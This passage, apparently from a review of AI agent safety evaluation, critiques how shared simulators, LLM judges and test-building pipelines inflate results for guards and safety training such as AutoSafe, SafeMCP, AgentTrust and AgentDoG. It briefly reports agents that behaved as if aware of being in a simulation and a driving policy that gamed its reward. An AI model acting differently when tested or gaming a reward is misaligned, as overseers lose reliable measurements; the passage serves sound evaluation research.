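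A more capable simulator did not always produce a better assistant. Suh and colleagues moved the persona user to newer models, including one more than twice the size, but the resulting assistants did not improve significantly. They suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical person. Enlarging the WildChat user from 7 to 32 billion parameters did help, raising the win rate over the untrained assistant on WildBench from 67.9% to 75.0%.

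This experiment measured the helpfulness of one small assistant, not its safety. The same weakness could matter in safety tests, because they also use simulated users. If the simulated employee in the office example always names the right supplier and account, the test won't show what the agent does when a real employee forgets to name them.

### Safety training and tests from the same pipeline

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed AutoSafe, a method for making agents safer without collecting dangerous data from the real world. AutoSafe generates its training data in two stages, using GPT-4o for most of the roles.

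In the first stage, a generator receives a set of tools and a type of harm, such as financial loss, and writes a user request that could lead to that harm. An agent starts on the request, and an evaluator checks each action. If the action is safe, a simulator makes up the tool's reply and the agent continues. If it is unsafe, the pipeline saves everything up to that point as a risk scenario.

In the second stage, the pipeline gives an agent the saved scenario. If the evaluator rejects the agent's next action, another model generates an explanation of what was wrong and the agent tries again, up to ten times. The pipeline saves the first action that passes. Zhou and colleagues then train the agent to take these safe actions on its first try.

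They tested four open models before and after training. One test set consisted of 50 scenarios from AutoSafe itself. For another, they took tasks from ToolEmu, the emulated test environment described earlier, and ran them through AutoSafe's first stage to get 50 more. The last set came from people. Three annotators collected 50 terminal commands, tried them on real systems and identified 32 practical cases that carried a risk. These are the average shares of cases in which the agents acted safely:

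| Test set | Cases | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSafe's own scenarios | 50 | 18.7% | 67.5% | 48.8 |
| ToolEmu tasks run through AutoSafe | 50 | 27.0% | 68.5% | 41.5 |
| Cases collected by people | 32 | 36.0% | 64.9% | 28.9 |

The gain from training is smaller on tests that are less like AutoSafe's, as we would expect if overlap bias explains part of it. But the trained agents scored between 65% and 69% on every test. The gain varies almost entirely because the untrained agents did much worse on AutoSafe's scenarios.

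How AutoSafe chooses scenarios could explain this. It saves a scenario only when an agent has already failed, which tends to select cases that untrained agents get wrong. This makes untrained agents look worse than they are and inflates the measured gain, much as choosing filters by their scores inflated the winner's result in the last section.

A more innocent explanation is that the sets contain different kinds of tasks. In 28% of AutoSafe's own scenarios the user is malicious, and untrained agents rarely refuse such users. The ToolEmu set contains no malicious users, and the cases from people all involve a terminal, so AutoSafe's own scenarios may be harder. But harder scenarios should also have lowered the trained agents' scores, unless familiarity with the pipeline made up the difference. Overlap could therefore still have contributed, and these averages can't separate the two explanations.

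The smaller gains on the cases from people could also be due to chance, since there are only 32 of these cases and each is worth about 3 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 10 safe cases to 20, a gain of 31 points with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 8 to 54. That range includes its 50-point gain on AutoSafe's own scenarios. All four models gained least on the cases from people, but they were all tested on the same 32, so this is weaker confirmation than four separate experiments would be.

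The choice of baselines limits the result more seriously. On the two sets from the pipeline, Zhou and colleagues also tested a safety instruction in the prompt and a method called Reflection, in which an agent checks each action before taking it and reconsiders if it looks unsafe. Reflection closely resembles AutoSafe's second stage, except that it checks actions while the agent works instead of while the training data is being prepared. Reflection averaged 42.5% on AutoSafe's scenarios and 38.0% on the ToolEmu set. AutoSafe's lead over Reflection is 25 points on the first and 30.5 on the second, much less than its gain over an untrained agent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the lead on AutoSafe's scenarios was only 6 points, or three cases out of 50.

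The results for the 32 cases from people include neither of these baselines, so the only comparison outside the pipeline is with an untrained agent. That comparison is reasonable evidence that the training helps somewhat on cases people chose, but it doesn't show whether adding a sentence to the prompt would have helped nearly as much.

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same main figures in the version that appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. That version added a test of whether the method depends on GPT-4o as the source of its training data, replacing it with either Claude 3.5 or a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% with GPT-4o's data, 60% with Claude's and 76% with Qwen's. A second agent scored between 68% and 70% with all three.

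The method evidently doesn't need one particular model to write its training cases. But the new results all come from AutoSafe's own 50 scenarios, so the test cases were still made the same way as the training data. Zhou and colleagues had also used a Qwen model to make those scenarios, which might have helped the agent that scored 76%. However, the difference between that score and the 62% is seven cases out of 50, and the second agent had no similar increase.

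Another experiment left two types of harm out of the training data and then tested agents on them. The agents did far better than untrained ones and only 2 to 4 points worse than agents trained on every type. This is evidence that they hadn't just memorised the types of harm. But the test cases came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the agents would already have been familiar with any quirks of its simulator.

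The 2026 version also has results from a second LLM judge and from a fixed rule that searches for dangerous commands, but only for trained agents. Without scores for the untrained agents, readers can't use these results to calculate a gain.

### A look-ahead model that practised on the test's tools

A defence can also contain a simulator. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts one on the server that gives an agent its tools. When the agent makes a tool call, a language model predicts what will happen next. If the model predicts harm, the defence blocks the call. It also hides any tools that would be dangerous in the predicted situation, so that the agent has to find another way to do its job.

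The look-ahead model learned to make these predictions in simulated environments with tools from ToolEmu and from AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes both harmful and harmless requests. Wang and colleagues then tested the defence on ToolEmu, on AgentHarm and on 112 prompts of their own. The model had therefore already been trained to predict how the tools in the first two tests behave, though this does not mean it had seen the tests' tasks.

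On ToolEmu, with GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP raised the safety rate from 42% to 99%. The next-best method, RL-Guard, reached 89% but left the agent much less useful. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose guard model, reached 41%, no better than no defence. Wang and colleagues attribute the other methods' weaker results to their failure to model how the environment changes. That may be right, but Llama Guard 3 had no special training on these tools, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from that of knowing the tools.

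Without the stage that trains it to predict what tools will do, SafeMCP's score for harmful behaviour on AgentHarm rose from 0.19 to 0.26, so that stage clearly contributes something. But this ablation helps only a little, because the ablated version was still trained on data from the same environments in the later stages. A cleaner test would train the look-ahead model on one collection of tools and test it on another.

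Whether the overlap matters depends on how people will use the defence. If a company can train the look-ahead model on its own server's tools before switching it on, its conditions will be much like those in the test. The results are probably too optimistic for a company that installs the defence without this training. Wang and colleagues list transfer to new domains without extensive local data as a goal for future work.

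### Simulator faults that affect every agent

Simulators can distort results even when nothing has been trained in them. In a 2026 exercise, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested whether agents leak private data during routine office work, such as welcoming new employees or handling refunds. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues report that the model playing the user sometimes swapped roles with the agent, that some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation, and that the LLM judge did not always interpret the criteria as the institutes had intended.

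Faults that affected every agent equally would cancel out of any comparison between agents. The exercise provides a rare chance to check whether they do, because the institutes agreed on 12 scenarios and then built separate systems to run them. They tested the same three agent models, with ten runs per scenario. For the six scenarios that Singapore designed, the results were:

| Agent model | All criteria for the task met, Singapore's system | All criteria for the task met, Korea's system | Task and safety criteria all met, Singapore's system | Task and safety criteria all met, Korea's system |
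|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

Model B was the best at completing tasks in Singapore's system and the worst in Korea's. On the stricter measure, which also requires safe handling of data, it stayed first, but its lead over model C fell from 35 points to 8. Its safety record was nearly the same in both systems. It had no leaks in Singapore's and one unsafe run out of 60 in Korea's.

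The two systems differed in several ways that could have caused this. In Singapore's system, the agent and the simulated user took turns speaking. In Korea's, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything, so an agent that rarely did so would miss information it needed. Singapore's system also used more simulated services, while Korea's connected some of its tools to live ones. The same language model played the user and judged the runs in both systems, so two entirely separate systems might have disagreed more.

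A simulator can also make an agent look safe by stopping it too early, for example before it can leak information in an email. To avoid counting such cases as safe, the institutes marked a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent never reached the relevant step, and reported how often this happened. For model C on Korea's six scenarios, it happened with 2.5% of the criteria in Singapore's system and 19.1% in Korea's.

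Neither institute had fitted an agent to its system, so overlap with a method can't explain why model B's lead over model C shrank by 27 points. PDM-Closed's position relative to PlanTF moved by 21 points on the hard driving scenes. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a shift of that size after switching simulators isn't enough to establish overlap. The driving case is more persuasive because every planner that contained the formula did worse once the traffic stopped following it.

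## What happens when the same judge or scoring rule shapes the method and marks the result?

Replacing the traffic around PDM-Closed removed one overlap with the benchmark, but the planner still chose its path with a near-copy of the benchmark's scoring rule. The assistants trained with simulated users had a similar problem, because the two judges that rewarded them in training also seem to have marked them afterwards. This overlap is easy to miss because people think of a judge as part of the test and forget that it also helped to build the method.

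Suppose an LLM judge labels thousands of old payment records as safe or unsafe, engineers train the office filter on those labels, and the same judge then scores the test. The judge labels any payment that quotes an invoice number as safe, even when it is fraudulent. With no filter, 40 of the 100 planted instructions succeed, and 10 of those 40 involve an invoice number. The filter has learned the judge's error, so it stops the other 30 but lets all 10 through, and the judge counts no successful attacks. A second filter, built from records of real fraud, stops 25 of the 30 and 6 of the 10. Nine attacks get past this filter, compared with ten for the first, but it looks worse because the judge counts five successful attacks.

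### How a scoring rule gets into a method

A judge or scoring rule shapes a method most directly when it supplies the training reward, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. A judge can also filter the training data, as AutoSafe's evaluator did when it judged which actions were safe enough to learn from. PDM-Closed uses its internal score later, to choose among candidate actions while the system runs. The influence is less obvious when one language model writes the training data and the same model, or a closely related one, marks the result.

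People can also write the test's criteria into a method's instructions. Zhou, Jangam and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *SafePro*. Their benchmark has 275 harmful professional tasks, such as writing a legal memo that plays down a client's legal risks so that the firm keeps its fees. They asked three models whether each instruction was clearly unsafe, first without further guidance and then with definitions of the benchmark's risk categories. With the definitions, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 91.3% of the unsafe instructions, up from 73.1%, and GPT-5-mini recognised 88.4%, up from 81.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 92%.

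Zhou and colleagues compared two guard models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard. OpenAI's model accepts a custom safety policy, and they wrote one that matched the benchmark's criteria. With that policy, it detected 50.5% of the unsafe instructions. Qwen3Guard, which uses its own fixed categories, detected 10.9%. Custom policies are a real advantage for a company that knows what it wants to forbid. But only gpt-oss-safeguard was given the test's criteria, so the 40-point difference doesn't show which model would be better at catching a harm that nobody had listed.

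### A reward that matches the benchmark

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a driving policy on a reward that they openly designed to match a benchmark's score. The benchmark has 36 routes in a driving simulator called CARLA, with staged dangers along the way. Its driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. The reward for each moment of training has a similar form:

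reward = route completed in this step × soft penalties − final penalty

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for lapses such as speeding. A collision incurs the final penalty and ends the attempt, so the car gets no further reward. A car that finishes its route without an infraction gets both the highest possible reward and the highest possible driving score.

An earlier policy called Roach shows why this design is useful. Roach's reward depended on how closely the car matched the ideal speed, position and direction calculated by a hand-written planner. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car collected reward for as long as the light stayed red. In some training runs, the car learned to sit through green lights and wait for the next red one. If Roach's reward had also been the test score, this behavior would have scored well.

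A shared rule biases a comparison only where the rule differs from what people want. Most people want a driving policy to reach the destination without a crash, so it's legitimate to train for that and then test for it. Doing the same with an LLM judge's opinion of a good answer is harder to defend, because nobody can say exactly where that opinion is wrong.

CaRL's score is weaker evidence that the new reward caused the improvement. The final policy scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach under its original training settings. But Jaeger and colleagues also compared the two rewards under improved settings, changing only the batch size, which is the number of simulated moments behind each training update:

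| Batch size | Driving score with Roach's reward | Driving score with CaRL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

With small batches, the reward that matched the driving score produced a worse driving score. When each reward had its better batch size, the difference was 4 points, which could be due to chance because each had only five training runs. Most of the improvement came from scale. CaRL's score rose from 31 to 64 with 30 times as much simulated driving and even larger batches. The new reward also contributed to this gain, because training with Roach's reward had collapsed when the batches grew.

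The ranking also depends on how the score weights its parts. PlanT, a policy that learned by imitation, completed 96% of its routes on average and scored 62. CaRL completed only 82% but committed fewer infractions and scored 64. Someone who cares more about finishing routes might prefer PlanT. PDM-Lite, a hand-written baseline planner, beat both with 73, but it had the advantage of reading from the benchmark which staged danger was coming.

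On nuPlan, the benchmark from the last section, CaRL scored 90.6 in traffic driven by the formula, compared with 82.7 for Diffusion-Planner and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. It also had a better collision score than Diffusion-Planner (97.1 against 93.1), so it had not merely learned to collect points. A nuPlan test always lasts 15 seconds, even if the car arrives early, so Jaeger and colleagues had to add a constant reward during training to give the car a reason to stay careful until the end.

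A fault can persist through training and go undetected in testing if neither the reward nor the score penalises it. Jaeger and colleagues had no human data on what feels comfortable in CARLA's simulated cars, so they set wide limits on jerky driving and acknowledged that the ride might be uncomfortable in a real car. The driving score also doesn't measure how the policy would handle an unfamiliar town, because the policy trained in the same simulated towns used in the test.

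### When the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe an overlap that involves three models. A data generator writes example answers, a student trains on them, and a judge marks the student's own answers. Preference leakage occurs when the judge's relationship to the data generator inflates the student's score:

average score from a related judge > average score from an equally capable unrelated judge

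A student model trained on a generator's outputs picks up the generator's style and formatting along with its knowledge, and a related judge tends to score that style higher. This differs from self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, because the student wrote the answers. The judge and the generator are related if they are the same model, if one was produced by further training the other or by training on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

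For the main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, then did the same with a Qwen model. They started from versions without instruction training, since that training might already have included another model's outputs. The three models that wrote the training answers then served as judges, choosing the better of two trained models' answers to 1,305 questions from two public benchmarks.

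Every pair of students has two related judges, one for each student. The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate from its own judge exceeds the average of its win rates from both judges, and then takes the mean for the two students:

leakage score = ½ × [(own₁ − average₁) / average₁ + (own₂ − average₂) / average₂]

If the students are equally good and each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, the leakage score is 20%. For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern.

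The leakage score measures only disagreement between the two judges. The result for GPT-4o and Llama might therefore mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both judges reward the same style. In the second case, each judge would inflate the scores of both students, and the leakage score would be near zero.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using GPT-4o and Gemini with the Mistral students:

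| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student, so the preference persisted through an extra generation of training. A company could therefore have this problem without training directly on the judge's answers. The last row may understate the leakage because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and probably less capable. Random mistakes would push the win rates towards 50% and shrink the leakage score.

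The leakage score fell to 5.2% when the judges only chose between two existing answers and the students trained on those choices. This suggests that a judge passes on less of its preferences when it selects training data than when it writes it. Mixing in other data also reduced leakage, which grew with the share of answers from the related model and had no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

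Style accounts for much of the effect. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping their content. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is a poor check, because the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers even though a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

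Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones is especially useful, because two judges can differ in taste without either being wrong. Li and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared, each including one from a model related to GPT-4. They calculated how often GPT-4 preferred the related model's answer when people had preferred the other, and subtracted how often it did the reverse. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Rewording the judge's instructions didn't help, but a correction estimated from separate examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Without an unrelated judge marking the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the 17.8 points comes from leakage and how much from a preference that most judges share.

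These experiments measured the quality of chat answers. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming. Safety verdicts probably vary in the same way, because deciding whether an agent warned its user clearly enough takes more subjective judgment than deciding whether money reached an attacker's account.

### A simulator that keeps the score

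In *EIBench*, the benchmark of how well models handle people's emotions, one language model is both simulator and judge. It plays the user, and after each reply it updates two numbers, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the user's relationship with the tested model. The final numbers determine the score, which is positive if the user ends up in a better state. The experimenters also recruited people to compare pairs of unnamed models, and collected more than 4,000 verdicts. These are some of the scores, with each model's rank among the 15 tested:

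| Tested model | Qwen3-Max as simulator | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulator | Rank from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 (3rd) | 14.8 (11th) | 8th |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 (10th) | 23.3 (2nd) | 9th |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.4 (13th) | 17.6 (8th) | 12th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 (1st) | 24.0 (1st) | 4th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0 (4th) | 21.5 (5th) | 1st |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2 (8th) | 16.5 (10th) | 2nd |

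Qwen3-Max led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 6.2 points when Qwen3-Max was the simulator and trailed by 8.5 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was. People rated the two almost equally. Self-preference may be only part of the explanation. Switching the simulator from Qwen3-Max to DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 8.9 points, but it also raised the score of MiniMax-M2.5, which comes from a different company, by 9.2. Qwen3-Max also showed no clear bias towards other Qwen models. A newer one scored 17.9 with Qwen3-Max as the simulator and 19.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

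The two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but the correlation with people's ranking was 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, again excluding the self-scored models. Both simulators ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, while people preferred the two Gemini models. Based on a sample of conversations, the experimenters suggest that people liked how Gemini placed itself on the user's side, and that the simulators gave this less weight. Close agreement between judges from different companies therefore doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

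The experimenters also used Qwen3-Max's scores as a reward to train two smaller models, then tested them with both simulators:

| Trained model | Gain with Qwen3-Max, the training simulator | Gain with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3 | 13.1 |

The larger model lost about half its gain when the simulator changed. It beat all 15 original models when Qwen3-Max did the scoring, but fell behind seven of them when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. The smaller model kept nine-tenths of its gain, perhaps because it started out so poor that much of what it learned would raise its score under any judge.

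We can't attribute the loss to scoring alone, because changing the simulator also changed what the user said. But the smaller model's results suggest that scoring played a part. Its score fell most in comforting people and building rapport, where judges may differ on warmth, and less in admitting mistakes and refusing unreasonable demands. Some of the training clearly carried over. Both models also improved on two outside benchmarks, one with an older DeepSeek model as the simulator and one with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

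### Checks that found little effect

The three judges in *SafePro* ranked three agents in the same order. Each figure is the share of tasks in which the judge considered the agent's behaviour unsafe:

| Judge | GPT-5-mini as agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 as agent | Gemini 3 Flash as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 22.3% | 67.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.8% | 28.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.5% | 23.7% | 68.0% |

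Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest judge of every agent, including its own. After adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, no judge favoured its own agent by more than about one percentage point, or three tasks out of 275. This is good evidence against strong self-preference on these tasks. Bias would also have needed to be very large to change first place, since every judge rated Claude Haiku 4.5 more than 30 points safer than the next agent.

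The check could not detect the effect of training on a judge's verdicts, because Zhou and colleagues had not trained any of the agents that way. It also could not detect mistakes in the information shared by all three judges, who saw the same description of the possible harm and the same written criteria for safe and unsafe behaviour for each task. This probably made their verdicts more consistent, but if the criteria omitted a harm, all three were likely to overlook it. The judges were also instructed to count an agent as safe if it failed to complete the task, so all three could rate an agent safe simply because it was incompetent.

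Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the judge in *MEMBRANE* on a much larger scale. Membrane is a guard that keeps a memory of past attacks, each paired with a similar harmless request. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the protected model had refused a request. The researchers then reran all 14,584 stored judge calls with GPT-5-Mini on the same responses. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks, the two judges agreed more than 99.6% of the time for every system. No attack success rate or false refusal rate changed by more than 0.3 points, and the ranking of the guards stayed the same.

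However, the judge only had to recognise refusals, which two unrelated models can do without agreeing about what is harmful. If the guard blocked a request, the test ended without a judge, so neither model assessed whether the block was sensible. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots, Choi and colleagues scored the guards without a judge, by comparing each guard's decision with the benchmark's label for the request.

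The unguarded model's responses on HarmBench did need a judge, and GPT-5-Mini counted more of them as compliance than the first judge did. This raised the model's attack success rate by 10.4 points across all attacks combined. The comparison between guards didn't change, but every guard's gain over no protection would be about 10 points larger with GPT-5-Mini as the judge. Replaying the verdicts also couldn't reveal problems in the test cases, because those stayed the same.

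Another experiment with Membrane comes closer to testing what happens when the same judgments are used inside the method and to score it. The guard updated its memory as it encountered a stream of new attacks, using verdicts from a reviewer model of a different family. Choi and colleagues replaced those verdicts with HarmBench's correct labels. This changed the final result by at most 1.6 points on a 100-point scale that combines stopping attacks with allowing harmless requests. Access to the test's own labels would therefore have given the guard little advantage.

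### Errors that all the judges share

The correlated errors described earlier are a reason for caution about all these checks. For example, SafePro's three judge models come from three companies, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tried to separate the judge's influence on the score from the tested model's. They tested models of several sizes on eight Norwegian safety scenarios, including some models whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. A third model, the auditor, played the user and probed for unsafe behaviour. The tested model affected the score most, but the judge and the auditor also had substantial effects.

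Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the judge's effect cancels when the same judge scores two models, because a strict judge lowers both scores. Their statistical analysis can't establish this because it gives each judge one overall level of strictness. It can't represent a judge that is stricter with one model than with another, which would bias the comparison. They also found that the better judges rarely disagreed by more than one step on a five-step severity scale. This offers some support, but it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements favoured particular models.

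The local judges and the tested models all belonged to the Qwen3.5 family. Gautam and colleagues compared the judges with GPT-5 because they wanted a reference stronger than any local model. Among the cases that GPT-5 rated as serious failures, the smallest Qwen judge rated 44% as minor or acceptable. Two larger ones did so in about 10% of cases, and GPT-5 itself did so in 4% when it rated repeated runs. Because the comparison includes only failures that GPT-5 caught, it can't detect any that GPT-5 and the Qwen judges both missed.

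## What happens when the test tasks are built from the method's own idea?

A test can favour one method even if its judge never makes a mistake, because someone has to choose the test cases. If the office filter's engineers start from a list of five invoice frauds, they will probably write both the rules and the test cases for those five, and any rival will be tested on the same five. AutoSafe generated its test scenarios through an automated version of this process.

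A template can carry over in the same way. If every planted instruction in the training emails sits in the last line, the filter may learn to flag last lines, which will raise its score on a test written to the same template. Personal habits are harder to notice. An engineer who tends to give imaginary criminals suspicious names may write a rule that catches such names.

The list also determines which answers count as correct. Suppose the engineers decide that a first payment to a new supplier deserves a warning. Their own filter gives the warning because they wrote a rule for it. A rival filter that allows an honest first payment without a warning is marked wrong, even though nobody lost any money.

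### Rules and test cases by the same author

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, calls this problem "self-refereeing" and takes several steps against it. Because the results include details that many studies leave out, readers can work out where the measured lead comes from.

AgentTrust checks each action an agent proposes, such as a command or a web request, and labels it "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". Actions labeled "warn" still run, while those labeled "review" wait for a person or another check. The main version rewrites disguised commands in plain form, then applies 170 hand-written rules that look for patterns in the text.

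Yang wrote 300 test cases, 50 for each of six kinds of risk, and used them to guide the development of the rules. On the current version of those cases, an early release with 22 rules got 44.3% right. The next release, with 68 rules and broader patterns, got 94.0%. The score hardly changed as later releases grew from 86 rules to 170. We would expect this if the early additions filled the gaps that the 300 cases had exposed. But 22 rules may also have been too few for any test, and we can't tell the two explanations apart without scores for the old releases on other cases.

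Yang also decided the correct answers, following a written rubric. The rubric requires at least a warning when an action touches files that hold passwords or keys, and it lists typical file names. AgentTrust's rules check for several of the same names.

There is also a second set of 630 cases. These are the results on both, in percent:

| Method | Correct answers, 300 cases | Harmless actions flagged, 300 cases | Dangerous actions let through, 300 cases | Correct answers, 630 cases | Harmless actions flagged, 630 cases | Dangerous actions let through, 630 cases |
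|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty simple text patterns | 49.3 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 37.9 | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 44.7 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 55.1 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.3 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 85.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| AgentTrust | 95.0 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 95.4 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 90.5 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

NeMo Guardrails is an Nvidia framework for chatbots, which Yang adapted to judge actions. It could only output yes or no, so it got every case labelled "warn" wrong. The best baseline was DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model given a short set of instructions, which scored 12.7 points below AgentTrust on the 300 cases.

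Very little of that lead comes from telling harmless actions from dangerous ones. The set has 133 actions to allow and 129 to block. On these, AgentTrust made 10 mistakes, flagging 3 harmless actions and letting 7 dangerous ones through, while DeepSeek made 13, flagging 10 and letting 3 through. Over all 300 cases, AgentTrust made 15 mistakes and DeepSeek 53, so 35 of DeepSeek's 38 extra mistakes must involve "warn" or "review".

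Those two answers depend heavily on Yang's definitions. The rubric determines when an action deserves a warning, but DeepSeek's instructions did not include it. DeepSeek could also answer "review". Neither set contains a case with that label, so the answer always counted as a mistake, even when it would have stopped a dangerous action.

Warnings can still matter to users, because a model that blocks an action deserving only a warning gets in their way, and Yang found that DeepSeek leaned towards caution. But these results don't show that AgentTrust is better at spotting danger, which is how most readers would interpret a 12.7-point lead.

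### A second test, repaired along the way

Yang wrote the 630 cases after freezing the rules, to test whether the rules were too closely fitted to the original 300. But whenever a new case exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. The study discloses this and does not present the result as a score on unseen cases, but it gives no score from before the additions, so we can't tell how much the added rules contributed. It also reports two scores for the repaired rules, 95.4% and 96.7%, without explaining the difference.

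The rivals were scored on the same test without any repairs. DeepSeek scored 10.3 points lower than AgentTrust but was better at telling harmless actions from dangerous ones. It let through about 6 of the 344 dangerous actions, compared with 22 for AgentTrust, and flagged 6 of the 188 harmless ones, compared with 4. Yang nevertheless writes that AgentTrust "dominates on every dimension".

The combined version shows how much the labels influence the ranking. When DeepSeek checked every action the rules had not blocked, the number of dangerous actions let through fell from 22 to 1, while the number of harmless actions flagged rose from 4 to 9. A company protecting important data would probably welcome that trade-off. Accuracy still fell by about 5 percentage points, because the combined version disagreed with the labels more often about warnings and reviews.

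The 300 cases also contain an example of an author's habit. Some of the imaginary attackers use website names built on words like "evil" and "attacker". Four rules that match these names raise the score from 95.0% to 97.0%, or six more cases. Yang rightly keeps these rules out of the product and the main result. The effect is small, but invented website names are unusually easy to find and remove. A habit of phrasing dangerous commands in a particular way would be much harder to detect.

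The choice of cases also affects which parts of a method seem useful. About 95 of the 630 cases contain disguised commands. Without the step that rewrites them, AgentTrust's score falls from 95.4% to 90.3%, so this step accounts for about half of its lead over DeepSeek. Removing it makes no difference on the 300 cases, few of which contain disguised commands. Another component, which looks for dangerous sequences of actions, makes no difference on either set because every case consists of a single action. It may be valuable in practice, but Yang would need cases with several actions to find out.

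### One list of risks for training and testing

A guard model learns from examples, so its developers can build their own list of risks into it through the training data. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces a guard that reads the full record of an agent's run and decides whether any step was unsafe. The laboratory classifies each risk by where it came from (8 categories), how the agent failed (14) and what harm resulted (10). For each training record, the laboratory's pipeline picks one category of each type, and language models write a matching task, tool calls and replies.

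The same method produced ATBench, a benchmark of 500 records, half of them unsafe. The developers used a separate set of tools for ATBench, so AgentDoG could not do well just by remembering tools from its training. Four language models voted on the labels, and people reviewed every record on which the models disagreed about safety. These are sensible precautions, but AgentDoG had still trained on many records with the same categories and the same way of planting a risk.

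The developers also tested AgentDoG on R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, two benchmarks from other groups. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4-billion-parameter version) | 92.7 | 81.2 | 93.0 |
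| ShieldAgent, another guard | 84.6 | 82.9 | 70.9 |
| PolyGuard, another guard | 67.0 | 55.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.8 | 78.2 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.7 | 78.6 | 86.3 |

The comparison with ShieldAgent is consistent with AgentDoG benefiting from its overlap with ATBench. AgentDoG leads ShieldAgent by 22 points on ATBench and by 8 on R-Judge, and trails it slightly on ASSE-Safety. Record length could also explain part of this pattern, since ShieldAgent may do worse on longer records, and ATBench's average about nine turns while R-Judge's average about five.

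The comparison with GPT-5.2 shows no such pattern, and AgentDoG beats it by 1 to 3 points on every benchmark. However, GPT-5.2 had its own advantage on ATBench, because it was one of the four models that voted on the labels. All four agreed on whether 273 of the 500 records were safe, and their verdicts became the labels. If GPT-5.2 gave the same verdicts when tested, it got all 273 right. ATBench may therefore have helped both AgentDoG and GPT-5.2.

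AgentDoG's widest lead is in identifying the source of a risk. A version trained for this task chose the right category for 82.0% of ATBench's unsafe records, compared with 41.6% for GPT-5.2, the best general model. The lead over the best general model was 10 percentage points for the type of failure and about 20 for the type of harm.

It is unclear how much of the 40-point lead reflects a better understanding of risk. Three of the general models in this comparison were among the four that voted on the categories, but when tested they matched the final labels only 23% to 42% of the time. If the three had voted as they later answered, a majority vote could hardly have produced those labels. Either people changed many of the labels, or the models answered differently when they had the full annotation rules. If the rules made the difference, much of AgentDoG's lead comes from having learned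 the laboratory's definitions, which a user could also write into GPT-5.2's instructions.
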